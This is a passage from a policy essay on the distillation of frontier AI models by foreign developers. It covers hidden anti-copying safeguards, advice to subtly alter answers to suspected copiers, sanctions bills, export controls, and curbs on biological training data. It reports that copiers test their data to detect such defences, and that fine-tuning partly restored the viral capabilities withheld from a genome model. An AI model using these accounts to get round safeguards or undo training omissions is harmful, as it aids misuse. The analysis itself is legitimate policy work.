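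Accounts differ on what the hidden safeguards were for. WinBuzzer says they were meant to prevent distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic had promised from the start to tell users when it blocked distillation. The model's technical documentation described a separate safeguard on work to develop frontier language models, but the launch announcement did not mention it. Besides limiting copying, such a restriction could keep a developer trying to catch up from using the model as an engineer.

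In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. Their advisory also says that some copiers check the quality of the data they collect to detect such defences. A large developer that tests its data would therefore lose weeks at most, while a small one might waste a whole training run.

### Shared warnings and selective release

The agencies also recommended that companies look for suspicious accounts, prompts and patterns of use, and share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and resellers. Anthropic was already doing both. Sharing helps because someone copying a model may spread their requests over several sellers and look ordinary to each of them. But one company's mistake could get an honest customer banned everywhere.

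CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes an October proposal in Congress to have NIST, the American standards agency, write official guidance. This could help smaller sellers that have no security team, but it would not require them to turn away paying customers.

Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic has done with some of its Mythos models, is the most reliable company measure. It can delay copiers by as many months as the restriction lasts. But everyone outside the chosen group loses the model's benefits, including small companies that could have used it to find flaws in their own software. Like secrecy about methods, restricting access also concentrates power and weakens outside scrutiny.

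### Sanctions and bills

The main American proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would order an assessment of copying by foreign companies and create a public list of offenders. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, says it would also authorise sanctions and let the government put offenders on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*) by 43 votes to 0, but The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists the votes of both chambers as pending. The bill lapses if this Congress does not pass it before the next one meets in January 2027.

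The government has threatened to act without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July, the day before the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, had suggested that companies' own defences made government action less urgent.

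Z.ai's history is a reason to doubt that adding a company to the Entity List would achieve much. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the company has since released some of the strongest open-weight models in the world. The listing may have made chips harder for Z.ai to get, but it did not stop the company from using Claude through resellers.

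China has answered each threat with one of its own, first in July (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)) and again in September. If its countermeasures included an order to keep weights private, small groups everywhere would lose their best source of free models, and American sanctions would unintentionally have slowed the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Other American proposals would restrict who may use Chinese models. One bill would keep them out of federal agencies, and a clause in the Senate's draft defence budget would do the same for the Defense Department. Chinese developers might lose some customers under these rules but would hardly fall further behind. Zhou reports that the Senate's clause also covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones by distillation, so it could apply to American models such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose fine-tuning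 began with data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

How much sanctions could achieve depends on how much copying helps, and the evidence so far is hard to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index.

| Date | Approximate American lead |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
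| January 2025 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 points |

The American lead tripled during 2025, even though several Chinese companies were already copying on a large scale, according to the advisory. Copying may have helped less than the agencies believe, or the lead might have grown even more without it. SCSP itself warns against inferring a cause from the narrowing.

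*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that officials should find out how much copying contributes before they restrict anything. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues for acting now, but against fraud rather than distillation, because every AI company distils models and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the fraudulent distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it. A law against fraud is the better option because it would give researchers who study models' outputs less to fear than a law against distillation. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) also aims to reduce the risk to these researchers.

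### Export rules for models

The United States has twice tried to control the export of models themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department exempted open-weight models, and closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that a licence could not protect what anyone could download. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

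The rule would have put most followers only slightly further behind. Companies with secret weights already had no wish to give them to competitors, and requiring a licence would not have stopped thieves. The rule would mainly have been useful for making companies protect the weights they kept in foreign data centres.

The second attempt also restricted the use of a model. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the company suspended both models on 12 June. Two weeks later the government allowed some American companies access to Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions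 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The order thus delayed foreign users, including anyone trying to copy the model, by 18 days. Fable 5 had been on public sale for a short time before the suspension, so Moonshot had slightly longer to copy it than the 15 days its employee joked about. A few extra days in June would hardly change the conclusion about Kimi K3.

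### Biological data

Restrictions work better on information that few people already have. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, would sort biological data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular changes to the virus affect its spread. Only approved researchers could use this data, and only inside secure computer systems.

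Restricting this data could delay a small group without a laboratory by years, but it would delay a state with good laboratories only by the time needed to run its own experiments. It would delay neither if the data were already public, and the delay would end for both if a single country published the same measurements. The restrictions would also hinder people who develop vaccines and treatments, especially at small institutions that would struggle to get approval.

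Some makers of biological models have voluntarily left data out of training. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and certain toxins from the training data of the open version of its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the model was poor at predicting those viruses' sequences.

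In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo the omission. They trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting new viral sequences. It also identified variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training therefore undid part of the omission, but the ability it restored was weak.

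Leaving data out of training protects against people who use the model as released. A team that can find the missing sequences, many of which are public, and fine-tune the model on them might need only weeks to undo some of the effect. The protection therefore lasts longer when the missing data is also hard to get.

### One open release

A follower will take whichever route is fastest. If the routes to a capability take times T₁, T₂ and so on, then

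lag = the smallest of T₁, T₂, …

Suppose that copying a well-guarded model takes 12 months, copying a poorly guarded one takes four, and an equally good open-weight model comes out after three. Even if better defences doubled the 12 months, a follower would still wait only three. Anthropic makes a similar point when it urges other sellers to adopt its methods, since copiers will otherwise move to less protected models. Lawfare concludes in a headline that America won't beat the "distillation ecosystem".

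Guarding closed models delays people who are willing to use a downloaded model only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about three months in general capability and six to seven in hacking. If developers of open models rely on copying closed ones, defences against copying lengthen this lag by delaying their releases. Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of its main models, so delaying GLM-5.5 by a month could also delay a criminal by a month, unless another developer releases something as good in the meantime.

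Even a temporary delay is useful if defenders can finish their work sooner than attackers get the capability, or not long after. The period of exposure is

exposure = time defenders need − lag

or zero if the lag is longer. The table uses invented figures to show what two extra months would be worth, counting from when the leader first has the capability.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 5-month lag |
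|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in widely used software | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Preparing vaccines and protective equipment | 60 months | 57 months | 55 months |

The extra two months cut the exposure by a third in the first case and by less than 4 per cent in the second. Guarding closed models against hacking misuse is therefore worth some inconvenience to honest users, provided that the people who fix software get the models early. It does little against biological weapons, where only a delay of years would help much. Of the measures discussed here, only restricting new laboratory data might provide such a delay.
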